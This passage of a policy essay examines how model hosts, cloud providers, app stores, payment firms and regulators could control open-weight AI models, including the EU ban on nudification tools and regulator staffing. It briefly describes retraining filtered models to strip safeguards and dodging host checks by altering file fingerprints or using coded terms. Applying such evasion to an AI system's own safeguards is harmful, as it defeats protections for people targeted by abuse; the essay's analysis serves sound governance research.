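MacCarthy's idea of relying on the companies that store and run models is attractive because there are few such companies. Hawkins (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, examined two hosting platforms and found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate particular people, most on a single site, Civitai. A regulator could contact Civitai instead of trying to trace thousands of anonymous uploaders. It would have the same option of going to the host if 1,000 people published altered versions of a model that could help with a biological weapon.

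The drawback is that a host didn't make the model and often knows little about it. The usefulness of any intermediary, including a host, depends on what it can see.

### What each company can see and refuse

| Company | What it can see | What it can refuse | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | The files, their description, the uploader's account and the number of downloads | To store a model, or to let everyone download it | Copies on people's computers and on other sites |
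| Company that runs models for others | Requests and answers, within its privacy terms | A request, a customer or a whole model | Anyone who runs the model on their own equipment |
| Cloud provider | Who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long | A customer | Small jobs, and chips that people own |
| App store | The app, its advertising and its developer | A listing or an update | Websites, and apps installed from elsewhere |
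| Payment firm | The seller and the amounts | To process the seller's payments | Free models, and payment in cryptocurrency |

The best-known hosts are Hugging Face, the largest general platform for models, and GitHub, Microsoft's site for software of all kinds. Civitai specialises in image generators, and the Chinese company Alibaba runs ModelScope, its counterpart to Hugging Face. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) gave an early account of how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai decide what to remove. It also shows that one company can appear in several rows of the table. Hugging Face lets visitors try some models on its website and send others to Amazon's or Microsoft's servers with one click, and Civitai lets users generate images without downloading anything.

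A company that runs a model has much more control over its use than one that only stores it. In November 2023 Civitai extended its content rules to every image generated on its site, even unpublished ones. It could enforce this because its own service produced the images. But when Civitai tightened its rules that year, one user wrote that they had spent an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared. Civitai could not see what the user did with the downloaded copies.

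Which of these companies matters most depends on how much hardware a model needs. Hawkins found that making an image model of a particular person can take as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A hobbyist can own such a card, so cloud providers can do little to prevent this. The largest open-weight language models need several server chips to run, so most users have to rent the chips or pay a company that already has them. Cloud providers and companies that run models are therefore a better point of control for advanced hacking models than for image generators. This advantage is temporary, because models that run on consumer graphics cards soon reach similar performance.

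### Identity checks on people who rent chips

Several proposals would require cloud providers to know who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity of any customer who bought enough compute to train a covered model, record what the compute was for, and be able to shut down the customer's models.

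These checks suit the training of very large models, which takes thousands of chips for months, but they would miss most of the people who alter a finished model. The retraining attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took 17 hours on two chips, which costs about $60 at the rental price used earlier. By the usual formula, the attack used about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the amount that would have triggered SB 1047's check.

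A provider could instead identify every customer, however small. That would deter some people who need to stay anonymous and would help investigators after an attack. But to learn what a customer was doing, the provider would have to inspect the customer's data, and hospitals and banks rent servers on the understanding that nobody will. A determined customer could also use a front company or rent chips in a country without such a rule. Identity checks are fairly cheap and worth having, but they are more useful for finding attackers afterwards than for stopping them.

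### From upload to the next copy

A host's control over models begins with its rules for uploads. In its first terms of service, in 2021, Hugging Face reserved the right to remove anything that caused concern but included almost nothing else about models. In 2022 a YouTuber, Yannic Kilcher, uploaded GPT-4chan, an open model he had retrained on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful forum. He had already used it to post over 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive at first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and the site's trial version was switched off, but staff later blocked all access to the model.

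By August 2023 Hugging Face restricted a long list of content, including malware and anything that "promotes" high-risk activities such as weapons development. Such a list works best against models whose authors advertise a bad purpose. Gorwa and Veale point out that a host could judge a model by what its author intended, what people have done with it, or what it could do. Intention is the easiest to judge, because the model's title and description often reveal it. To find misuse, a host has to watch what happens away from its site. A capability trigger requires the host to judge what a model could do, which takes expertise.

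Hosts can go further by screening uploads. In late 2023 Civitai ran every uploaded image through an automated classifier. A person also checked new images from any model marked as depicting a real person or a child, but Civitai relied on uploaders to mark their own models, which someone making illegal material would not do. Gorwa and Veale suggest that hosts search model descriptions for suspicious words and hire staff to look for dangerous uploads. Word searches would catch careless uploaders, though reporters at the news site 404 Media had already found people using coded terms to hide whom a model depicted.

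A host can restrict access to a model instead of removing it. Hugging Face lets developers require users to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading. For Llama 2, Meta supplied a list of approved email addresses. But Hugging Face didn't verify contact details at the time, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that an unverified form may be little more than "friction theatre". Hugging Face's staff had also looked for a way to limit GPT-4chan to research but couldn't find one. Restricting access also stops working once one approved user leaks the files. Meta offered the original LLaMA only to researchers, and somebody soon put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single company controls.

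Most removals start with a complaint. Under EU law, a host becomes liable for illegal material if it knows about the specific material and doesn't act quickly. The complaint has to be precise enough for a diligent business to recognise the problem without a detailed investigation. A complaint about a model named after an actress and illustrated with fake nudes of her could easily meet that standard. A complaint that a language model gives unusually good advice on growing viruses probably couldn't, because someone would have to test the model to check the claim. Gorwa and Veale propose standard "evidence packs" that specify what a complainant should submit. For biology, the pack might contain the dangerous answers themselves, so a host would need a secure way to receive it or a government laboratory to vouch for the evidence.

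Models can reappear after they are removed. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that undressed women in photographs, withdrew it after an outcry. Other people reconstructed the model and posted it on GitHub, which disabled their versions, but Gorwa and Veale still found several on the site in autumn 2023. A host can block exact copies by comparing a file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with those of files it has removed. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so anyone who trains the model for one more step can get past the check. Civitai later offered a storage feature called Vault, which it advertised as preserving users' access to models it had deleted.

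Public records show little about how well these controls work. Hugging Face's log of takedown requests from governments and companies had ten entries in November 2023. GitHub publishes the full text of the requests it receives, so outsiders can judge whether a removal was justified. Neither company's records show how many dangerous models drew no complaints.

### The European ban on tools for sexual images

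The EU's ban on tools that make sexual images of real people, or of children, is the closest working example of a capability rule for cheap models. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban was not in the Commission's original proposal for the AI Omnibus. The member states and the European Parliament each added a version during negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

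The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits a provider from putting an AI system on the market if the system is intended to make such images. It also prohibits this if the system's design, training or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. The measures must take account of foreseeable misuse, and the provider must also correct observed or reported misuse.

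The second situation is a capability trigger with an exception for good safeguards. It applies regardless of how much compute the system took or how much revenue its provider has. A company may build an image generator that can produce nudes of real people, because the preamble says the ban shouldn't stop developers from creating that ability. The company then has to prevent the prohibited use, for instance by cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably make the images less likely. That standard will rise as safeguards improve, without legislators having to amend the law.

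The definitions are narrow enough for an inspector to apply. An image must realistically show an identifiable person and either reveal intimate parts or depict explicit sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. The rule on adults doesn't cover cartoons, bikini pictures or medical images. A person or business using a system breaks the law only if the purpose is to make prohibited material, so producing such an image by accident isn't an offence. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than double the maximum for breaking the systemic-risk rules.

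It is less clear how the ban applies to open-weight models. Under the preamble, what a provider must do after somebody gets around its safeguards depends partly on the system's release strategy, "such as open-source releases", apparently because a developer can't repair downloaded copies. But it is unclear from the text whether fifteen minutes of fine-tuning on 20 photographs is a "significant technical modification". If it is, only the person who did the fine-tuning is responsible, not the developer of the original image generator. If it isn't, almost any open image model could be illegal. The Commission's guidelines may answer this, but companies have to comply before the guidelines are final. They exist only in draft, and the consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

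The prohibition also leaves a gap for hosts, because it applies to anyone who puts a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, and doesn't mention sites that store other people's models. The AI Act treats a model as a component of a system, so a file on Civitai that needs separate software to run may not be an AI system at all. Gorwa and Veale noted that the authorities enforcing the Act can use general product-safety powers to order online intermediaries to remove material. A regulator could therefore probably get a particular model taken down, but the ban doesn't require the host to keep looking for others.

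### British and American law

British law has treated some tools like the images they produce for much longer. Its law on child abuse images covers computer-generated "pseudo-photographs", including data that somebody could convert into one. Gorwa and Veale think a generative model would qualify in some circumstances. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, explicitly covers image generators. It sets out an offence of making, possessing or supplying one that was made or adapted to produce such material. The words "made or adapted" exclude an ordinary image model that someone might misuse, so the offence is narrower than the EU ban but easier to prove. Legislation passed in 2025 also made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

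American federal law focuses on the images themselves. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a procedure for removing them on request (IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*). Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a request. The offence doesn't cover someone who offers a tool for making the images but never publishes one.

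Britain now also has a 48-hour deadline for removing images, while the EU has none, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). The EU has therefore gone further than the United States against the tools but less far against the images. Only a removal deadline helps a woman whose picture is already online, but it doesn't stop the tools from being used to make more.

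### How many tools remained

Apple and Google banned undressing apps from their stores well before the EU acted. For *Broken Promises*, the Tech Transparency Project checked in January 2026 whether the bans worked. It searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the apps it found, along with others from a list supplied by CNBC. It used only the apps' free features and tested them on AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist.

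They found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress a woman or put her in minimal clothing. Because 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. One that produced a video of a topless woman on request had an Apple age rating of 9 and up. Another blurred its nude picture and displayed a warning, then invited the user to tap to see it. The apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times and earned $117 million, of which the stores take up to 30%.

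Many of these were general video or face-swapping apps, so most of the downloads probably had nothing to do with undressing anyone. Some of the pictures, such as those of women in bikinis, would be legal under the EU ban. Even so, the test was simple, and the stores could have run it themselves. By the group's count, Google removed 31 of the apps and Apple removed 27 after receiving the list, leaving 24 in Google's store and 20 in Apple's. Google was still reviewing its store, and several developers had promised fixes.

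The stores responded quickly when given a list of apps, but did much worse at finding them on their own. Three months later, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) found that both stores were still approving some undressing apps, and that the stores' search suggestions and advertisements sometimes led users to these apps. The apps in the new study had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue, according to Business Today's *Banned but booming* (2026). Lifetime downloads can't fall, so the two studies must have counted different apps, and the lower download total in the new one isn't evidence that the problem had shrunk.

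Both studies predate the EU ban taking effect, so they measure how companies enforced their own rules. Stores might be more careful if they faced a fine of 7% of turnover, but the ban applies to the apps' providers. In January, at least one provider gave an address in China and another appeared to be in Indonesia.

Material on the wider web is even harder to control. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes or leaked pictures for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament. Manipulated sexual images of eight women were still online. The names or portraits of 22 members appeared on pages that linked directly to AI tools. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages on domains that had been taken down.

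Shultz and colleagues observe that the EU's strongest platform duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small sites, often in other countries. Size triggers for developers have the same weakness. GitHub had 11 to 12 million monthly users in the EU in August 2023, far below the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably much smaller. A law meant to control dangerous models through hosts should therefore apply to any site that distributes them, whatever its size, with lighter paperwork for small ones.

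### Payment firms and the move to other sites

Payment companies have been more effective than most regulators. In 2023, after criticism, Civitai banned sexual images of real people but kept hosting models that imitated them. It banned those models in May 2025 under pressure from its payment processors, because it could not easily do business without card payments. Shultz and colleagues want to give payment firms, app stores, hosts and domain registrars legal duties to check whom they serve. They also favour liability for failure to prevent abuse, a British approach under which a company is liable for certain offences by others unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent them.

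The aftermath of Civitai's ban shows the limits of relying on one company. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had saved the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. If Hawkins's count of 35,000 is close to the number banned, about one in seven reappeared there within two months. Others will have gone elsewhere or stayed on private computers.

Moving is inconvenient for users, however. Civitai had large preview pictures, ratings and a way to generate images on the spot, and Gorwa and Veale quote users who found Hugging Face much harder to browse. If a tool disappears from the app store, a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up, but someone who already knows how to run a model at home won't. Gorwa and Veale thought malicious sites might be driven off the open web and onto networks such as Tor, which hide a website's location. One marketplace,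 Shoggoth, had already launched in 2023 on peer-to-peer technology designed to make removal impossible. Pushing a tool onto such networks still reduces the number of people who use it, which is worthwhile when the harm depends on that number.

### Testing by hosts, and removing too much

No host can thoroughly test everything it stores. Fully testing every model that Hawkins counted would cost $3.5 billion, at the $100,000 per model assumed earlier. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023. A legal duty to test every upload would therefore either force small hosts to close or lead to tests too superficial to be useful.

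If the law instead makes hosts liable for hazardous models they miss, they have good reason to remove any model they doubt. In the earlier screening example, only 18 of the 117 flagged models were hazardous. A host that could be sued for keeping a hazardous model, but not for deleting a harmless one, would delete all 117.

Hosts have already removed too much under milder pressure. In 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after the American recording industry complained. It restored the program after lawyers reviewed how it worked, and set up a $1 million fund to help other developers contest such claims. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing, citing a ban on political uses in the licence of some underlying software. Political satire is lawful in most democracies, but a host that enforces any condition a developer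 writes into a licence can end up suppressing it.

A better rule would make a host liable only after it receives a specific notice with adequate evidence, let the uploader appeal, and have a public body decide difficult cases. This is close to existing European law. It would protect lawful models better than a general duty to prevent harm, but it would take effect only after somebody noticed the danger, and by then people may have downloaded the model thousands of times.

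Since January 2023, China has required app stores to check that any app offering AI-generated media has completed a mandatory security assessment and registration, and to refuse or remove one that hasn't. Since September 2025, stores have also had to ask whether an app generates content with AI and check how it labels the results. An employee can do this by looking at documents, without testing the model, which makes it a much more realistic task for a store or host than measuring a capability. In 2023, Apple removed chatbot apps from its Chinese store because they lacked a permit. However, China's system also serves censorship, and it depends on a national register that Europe and the United States don't have for ordinary AI apps.

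### From sexual images to pathogens and hacking

Parts of the EU ban would work for other dangers. A law on biological capabilities could, like the ban, cover providers of any size, apply to systems that have the capability but lack safeguards, and punish users only for deliberate misuse.

A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus would be much harder to detect than an undressing tool. An undressing tool usually advertises what it does, and a tester can confirm it in a minute with a picture of someone who doesn't exist. A dangerous biological model may look like any other general assistant, and confirming the danger takes experts and perhaps a laboratory trial. Hosts can also act on complaints from people shown in fake nudes, but a pandemic's future victims can't warn them.

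Partial success also helps much less against pathogens. Removing half the undressing apps, or making them harder to find, probably prevents many abusive images. But if a model could help a novice obtain a pandemic virus, a malicious user with one remaining copy could cause most of the harm. Payment firms would be little help either, since the model could cause this harm without any paying subscribers.

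If hosts restricted hacking tools, the inconvenience would deter some of the many attackers, particularly those looking for easy money, but defenders want the same tools. GitHub hosts Metasploit, a widely used collection of working attacks that security staff run against their own systems. In 2021 GitHub removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software while hacking groups were using the same flaws. Security researchers objected because publishing such code is normal practice once a fix is available. GitHub settled on a narrower rule that applies when attackers use its servers to deliver malware. In those cases it can block automated downloads while leaving the code available to people. This would work less well for a model, because an attacker who has downloaded it once can use it to run attacks from their own machine.

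British terrorism law, for example, ignores these differences. It is a crime to distribute information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, and Gorwa and Veale think a language model that could restate the gist of a bomb-making manual would probably count as such information. Most capable models might then be illegal to host, and the authorities would have to choose which ones to pursue.

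For biology, model hosts would be most useful for checking that developers have tested their models before release. The law could forbid hosts to publish a highly capable new model until the developer supplies a certificate from an approved tester. A file fingerprint would work well here, even though it fails to catch altered copies, because the host only has to confirm that the uploaded file is the one that was tested. A general benchmark score could determine which models need a certificate, so nearly all uploads would be exempt. An altered version of a certified model would need its own certificate only if someone had trained it on hazardous biological material, and the host would mostly have to trust the uploader about that.

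Hugging Face and GitHub are American companies and would have to obey such a law in the United States. ModelScope might not, and the developers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could publish there. American and European regulators would have some influence through Alibaba, which sells cloud services abroad, but a complete block would require China to ask ModelScope for the same certificate.

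## Enforcement capacity and compliance costs when many are covered

If hosts had to ask for a certificate before publishing a highly capable model, a public body would have to approve the testers and investigate developers who cheated. Every rule described so far needs a body like this. Unless its staff grows too, the body can examine each developer less closely as the law covers more of them. Under a capability trigger, that number can grow without anyone deciding to expand it.

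### Days of attention per developer

A regulator's workload is roughly the number of covered developers multiplied by the time each review takes. Rearranging this gives the time available for each developer:

days per developer = staff × working days per year ÷ covered developers

A unit of 36 people who each work 200 days a year provides 7,200 working days. That allows 480 days for each of 15 developers, or 24 days for each of 300. The table shows the same calculation for two larger staffs, which correspond to European figures discussed below.

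| Staff | Days in total | For each of 15 developers | For each of 30 | For each of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 7,200 | 480 | 240 | 24 |
| 71 | 14,200 | 947 | 473 | 47 |
| 160 | 32,000 | 2,133 | 1,067 | 107 |

A regulator with 480 staff days for each company can have two or three people follow it all year, test its models and question its engineers. If the regulator has only 24 days per company, one person can spend about five weeks reading the company's filings and running ready-made tests. Giving 300 developers the attention that 15 receive would take 720 staff.

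These figures are too high, because staff also write guidance, answer complaints and defend decisions in court. If that work takes half their time, the 24 days fall to 12. As an example of close oversight, the US Federal Reserve in 2014 had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 3,000 to 4,000 staff days per bank.

A sensible regulator would spend more time on the most worrying developers. It could spend 480 staff days on each of the top ten and still have about eight for each of the other 290. But it has to know which ten those are, and false alarms also take up time. If the 36 staff had to follow up the 117 models flagged in the earlier screening example, they would have about 61 staff days for each and would spend most of their time on harmless models.

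AI tools may shorten reviews, since agents can already run benchmarks and read long filings. But developers can use the same tools to write longer filings, so the time saved is hard to predict.

### What the European regulators have

Counts of the EU AI Office's staff differ partly because they cover different units. Stan's July 2026 figure of 36 covers the unit that evaluates advanced models. Virkkunen told the European Parliament earlier that year that the whole office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a total of 71 staff in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected across the two in 2027.

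The EU AI Office has grown a good deal. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff in December 2024, only around 30 of them implementing the AI Act, and wanted more than 200 on implementation within a year (Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*). More recently, the think tank Pour Demain found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Even if the Commission fills all 40 new posts, the two units will have about 111 people.

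With 71 staff, the two units have a respectable 473 or so staff days for each of the roughly 30 companies that received the first information requests. But Virkkunen's office has had trouble finding senior people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the safety unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser. The Commission announced an adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, only as enforcement was about to begin. According to a summary of a New York Times investigation in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), staff and budget limits have already hampered enforcement.

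The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but national authorities have to deal with many of the cheaper tools. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) assigns banned practices to the office when one company provides both the model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large platform. National authorities are therefore usually responsible for a small company's undressing app built on someone else's image model.

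Many countries were slow to prepare for that job. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight of 27 entries (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). By 17 June, nine countries had designated both required types of authority, twelve had partly done so, and six had designated none, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. The ban on tools for sexual images took effect less than six months later.

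A country can name an authority to enforce its AI rules without giving it inspectors. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 72 bodies in 30 European countries and found that about two-thirds of the countries divide the work among existing regulators. Ireland divides it among 15. A medicines agency knows medical devices better than a new AI agency would, but 15 agencies can't each hire a team that can test a model. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that officials from several countries acknowledge limited capacity and see no quick solution.

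### Ten posts in California

California's staffing is much smaller. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two posts and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services to carry out SB 53, and eight posts and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice. In March, staff of the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review recommended leaving both requests open. The committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) also lists a slightly larger request from the emergency office, for three posts and $668,000 to help local governments plan for pets in evacuations.

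The two emergency staff would set up the incident reporting system and receive large developers' summaries of the risks from using models internally, which normally arrive every three months. Ten large developers would send 40 summaries a year. If the two staff did nothing else, they could spend a combined ten working days on each summary, or one day if there were 100 large developers.

SB 53 is manageable for this small staff because legislators removed much of the work. To answer opponents, they dropped independent audits planned from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Checking whether companies follow the frameworks they publish is harder. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, conclude that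 California will need a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The later jobs of three contributors to that report also illustrate the competition for experts. One has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic. The third, Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for a $1 billion trigger, has moved to OpenAI.

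New York's new office has more authority. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the office can make rules, and Davis Polk, another law firm, says it shares enforcement against large frontier developers with the state's attorney general. Its parent department's experience with banks should at least help it examine reluctant companies.

### Testers without powers, and powers without testers

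The bodies with the strongest technical records mostly can't punish anyone. Britain's AISI began with £100 million, which Transformer compares with €46.5 million for the EU AI Office. AISI can test models in depth, but it isn't a regulator and relies largely on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models. CAISI, in the US, also works mainly through voluntary agreements, and its predecessor received up to $10 million in the 2024 federal budget. California's Department of Justice can sue, but the eight posts it plans are for attorneys, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries.

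A law could combine state enforcement with CAISI's testing by letting California or New York ask CAISI for a test and use the result as evidence. This would cost less than building a laboratory in every state, but CAISI's time would become the bottleneck. Companies might also share less with CAISI voluntarily if its findings could lead to fines.

Some politicians want to create a new federal regulator instead. Representative Ro Khanna proposed a federal AI agency in 2026, and the Sanders–Casar bill would set up a whole department. A new agency could have its own pay scales and legal powers, but it would compete for the same few experts. The time it could spend on each developer would still depend on how many Congress told it to cover.

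Funding is the easier problem while the law covers only large companies. California's two funding requests total about $2.8 million a year. If ten large developers shared that cost, each would pay about $280,000, less than 0.06% of the top tier's revenue threshold. Bank and nuclear regulators already charge the firms they supervise. Charging 300 small developers for their own reviews would be far less reasonable.

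### What compliance costs a developer

Official estimates of SB 53's cost mostly cover the cost to the state. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) includes the Department of Justice's forecast of eight staff and $2 million a year, but no estimate of what a developer would spend. The two sides that lobbied over the bill described developers' costs without giving figures.

Supporters, led by the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, wrote that the bill would put no burden on smaller companies and would require little of large ones beyond what they already did voluntarily. The claim about large companies is plausible, since the leading laboratories already published safety frameworks. The claim about smaller companies is slightly too strong, because the law's lower tier includes reporting duties. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the paperwork would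 take money away from innovation, especially at start-ups. That objection fits the final law poorly, because start-ups rarely have enough revenue to need the detailed safety framework the group objected to.

European estimates of compliance costs cover high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and not frontier models. In its 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a supplier of a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. A supporting study, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, put the cost of a new quality management system (the procedures and records a company uses to control how it builds its products) at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

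The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the same study to argue that a business with €10 million in turnover could face costs of €400,000 and lose 40% of its profits. CEPS objected that this treated the costs of a firm with no existing quality system as typical. Both have a point, since a medical device company already has such a system and would mostly have to extend it, while a software start-up probably has none. Forecasts of the total cost to an economy therefore depend heavily on which kind of firm the forecaster assumes, and an interested party can choose the assumption that suits it even if each of its figures is correct.

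Neither estimate includes the expensive parts of frontier regulation, such as laboratory trials, protecting weights against foreign spies, or paying outsiders to attack the model. A large developer may spend many millions on these, but it might have spent much of that without the law, and only the extra spending counts as a cost of the law.

### Why the same bill is heavier for a small firm

Some compliance costs rise with the size of the business. A company with more users receives more incident reports, for example. Other costs are largely fixed, because someone has to read the law, write the procedures and set up a test whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. If two firms have the same fixed costs but one has a hundredth of the other's revenue, the smaller firm spends a hundred times as large a share of its revenue on them.

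By CEPS's figures, setting up a quality system costs a firm with €10 million in turnover between 1.9% and 3.3% of one year's turnover, compared with about 0.02% to 0.03% for a firm with €1 billion. Testing also takes up a larger share of a developer's budget as a capability becomes cheaper to produce. The $100,000 test assumed earlier adds about 0.14% to the cost of a $70 million training run, but 12.5% to the cost of the $800,000 run that could reproduce the same capability three years later.

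Large firms also get better at compliance. They can employ a permanent team, reuse a test on their next model, and call a regulator they already know. A small firm complying for the first time pays an outside lawyer to explain the requirements.

The burden of fixed compliance costs on small firms is a good reason to reduce those costs, for instance with standard forms or tests that a public body runs for free, but a weaker reason to exempt small firms altogether. If a $100,000 test makes a project unaffordable, that may be acceptable for the few potentially dangerous models that need the test, but it would be a bad result for the thousands that don't.

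### China's filing system, with hundreds of registrants

Since August 2023, China has required providers of certain public generative AI services to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator and chief online censor. The rule covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. The agency had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and the total has more than doubled since. Regulators enforcing Western frontier laws have had to process far fewer.

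The provider does most of the testing itself or pays somebody to do it. A technical standard issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks and sets pass marks:

- People must check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000 of the model's answers, at least 90% must be acceptable.
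- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

The last rule is a clever one, because it stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

The provider sends its results to the provincial branch of the regulator, which reviews the documents and can test the service before passing the case to the national office. Officials audit some companies in person. One in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that officials had carried out the audit in its conference room. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation, and the whole process took months.

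A company that builds an app on a model that has already passed the full assessment can usually register with the provincial office instead of repeating it. This lighter procedure keeps the number of full assessments manageable and moves most of the scrutiny to the relatively few companies that train or retrain models. It is similar to presuming that a derived model has its parent's capabilities.

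China's experience shows that a state can process hundreds of AI services if providers do the testing and local officials share the reviews. It is much weaker evidence that a state could screen hundreds of models for catastrophic dangers. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights, and a 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be acceptable for rude answers, but even one correct set of instructions for making a pandemic virus would be too many. Random sampling is also bad at finding rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 questions will miss the problem about 90% of the time.

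China's filing system covers services offered to the public but not research or internal use, so a laboratory could use a powerful model privately for months without filing. The regulator can also refuse a service for political reasons with little explanation. This makes companies cautious, but it would be unacceptable, and probably unlawful, in Europe or the United States.

### What happened when Texas and Colorado covered deployers

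Regulating the businesses that use AI covers far more companies than regulating developers. Texas and Colorado both tried to regulate these businesses through laws against discrimination. Discrimination in hiring and lending is a different problem from catastrophic misuse, so only how the two laws are administered is relevant here.

As first drafted, Texas's HB 1709 put duties on developers, distributors and deployers. Ordinary employers, lenders and landlords would have had to complete the impact assessments described earlier. Suppose 100,000 businesses each sent the state one assessment a year, and an official spent an hour on each. The reviews would take 12,500 eight-hour days, a year's work for more than 60 full-time staff, and an hour is only long enough to check that an assessment is complete.

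Texas dropped the idea of requiring private businesses to write routine assessments. The law it passed in June 2025, HB 149, instead forbids a short list of practices, including using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The state needs far fewer staff, but it has to wait for a complaint and then prove what the business intended.

Colorado's law of May 2024 kept the assessments but made them cheaper to supervise. As enacted, it required deployers of systems used for important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to run a risk-management programme, assess each system at least once a year, and tell the people affected. Deployers had to keep records of the assessments and give them to the attorney general on request, but didn't have to send every assessment to the state. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees were exempt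 from the most burdensome duties if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the bill with open reservations about how it would affect the industry and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They struggled to do so. Their first revision, in August 2025, only delayed the start date from February to June 2026, and the argument continued over how much paperwork to require of deployers.

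Keeping records for inspection saves time for the regulator but almost none for the business, which has to write the same assessment whether or not anyone reads it. In both states, the political resistance came largely from the burden of writing these assessments. A capability rule that covered every company using a dangerous open-weight model would probably meet the same resistance, and most of those companies would know less about the model than its developer does.

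### Ways to cover more developers with the same staff

Registration is the cheapest option. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a scheme in which developers would have to register their most advanced models with a national registry before offering them in the country. They would disclose details such as each model's size, its training data, the tests they had run and the risks they knew about. They wouldn't have to pass any test, and the government would keep the information confidential.

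Under Hadfield's proposal, commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, just as employers do if they fail to check that a new employee may legally work. Thousands of companies would then do some of the checking for the state, and foreign developers would have to register to reach those customers. The government could also suspend a registration, which would quickly stop law-abiding businesses from using the model.

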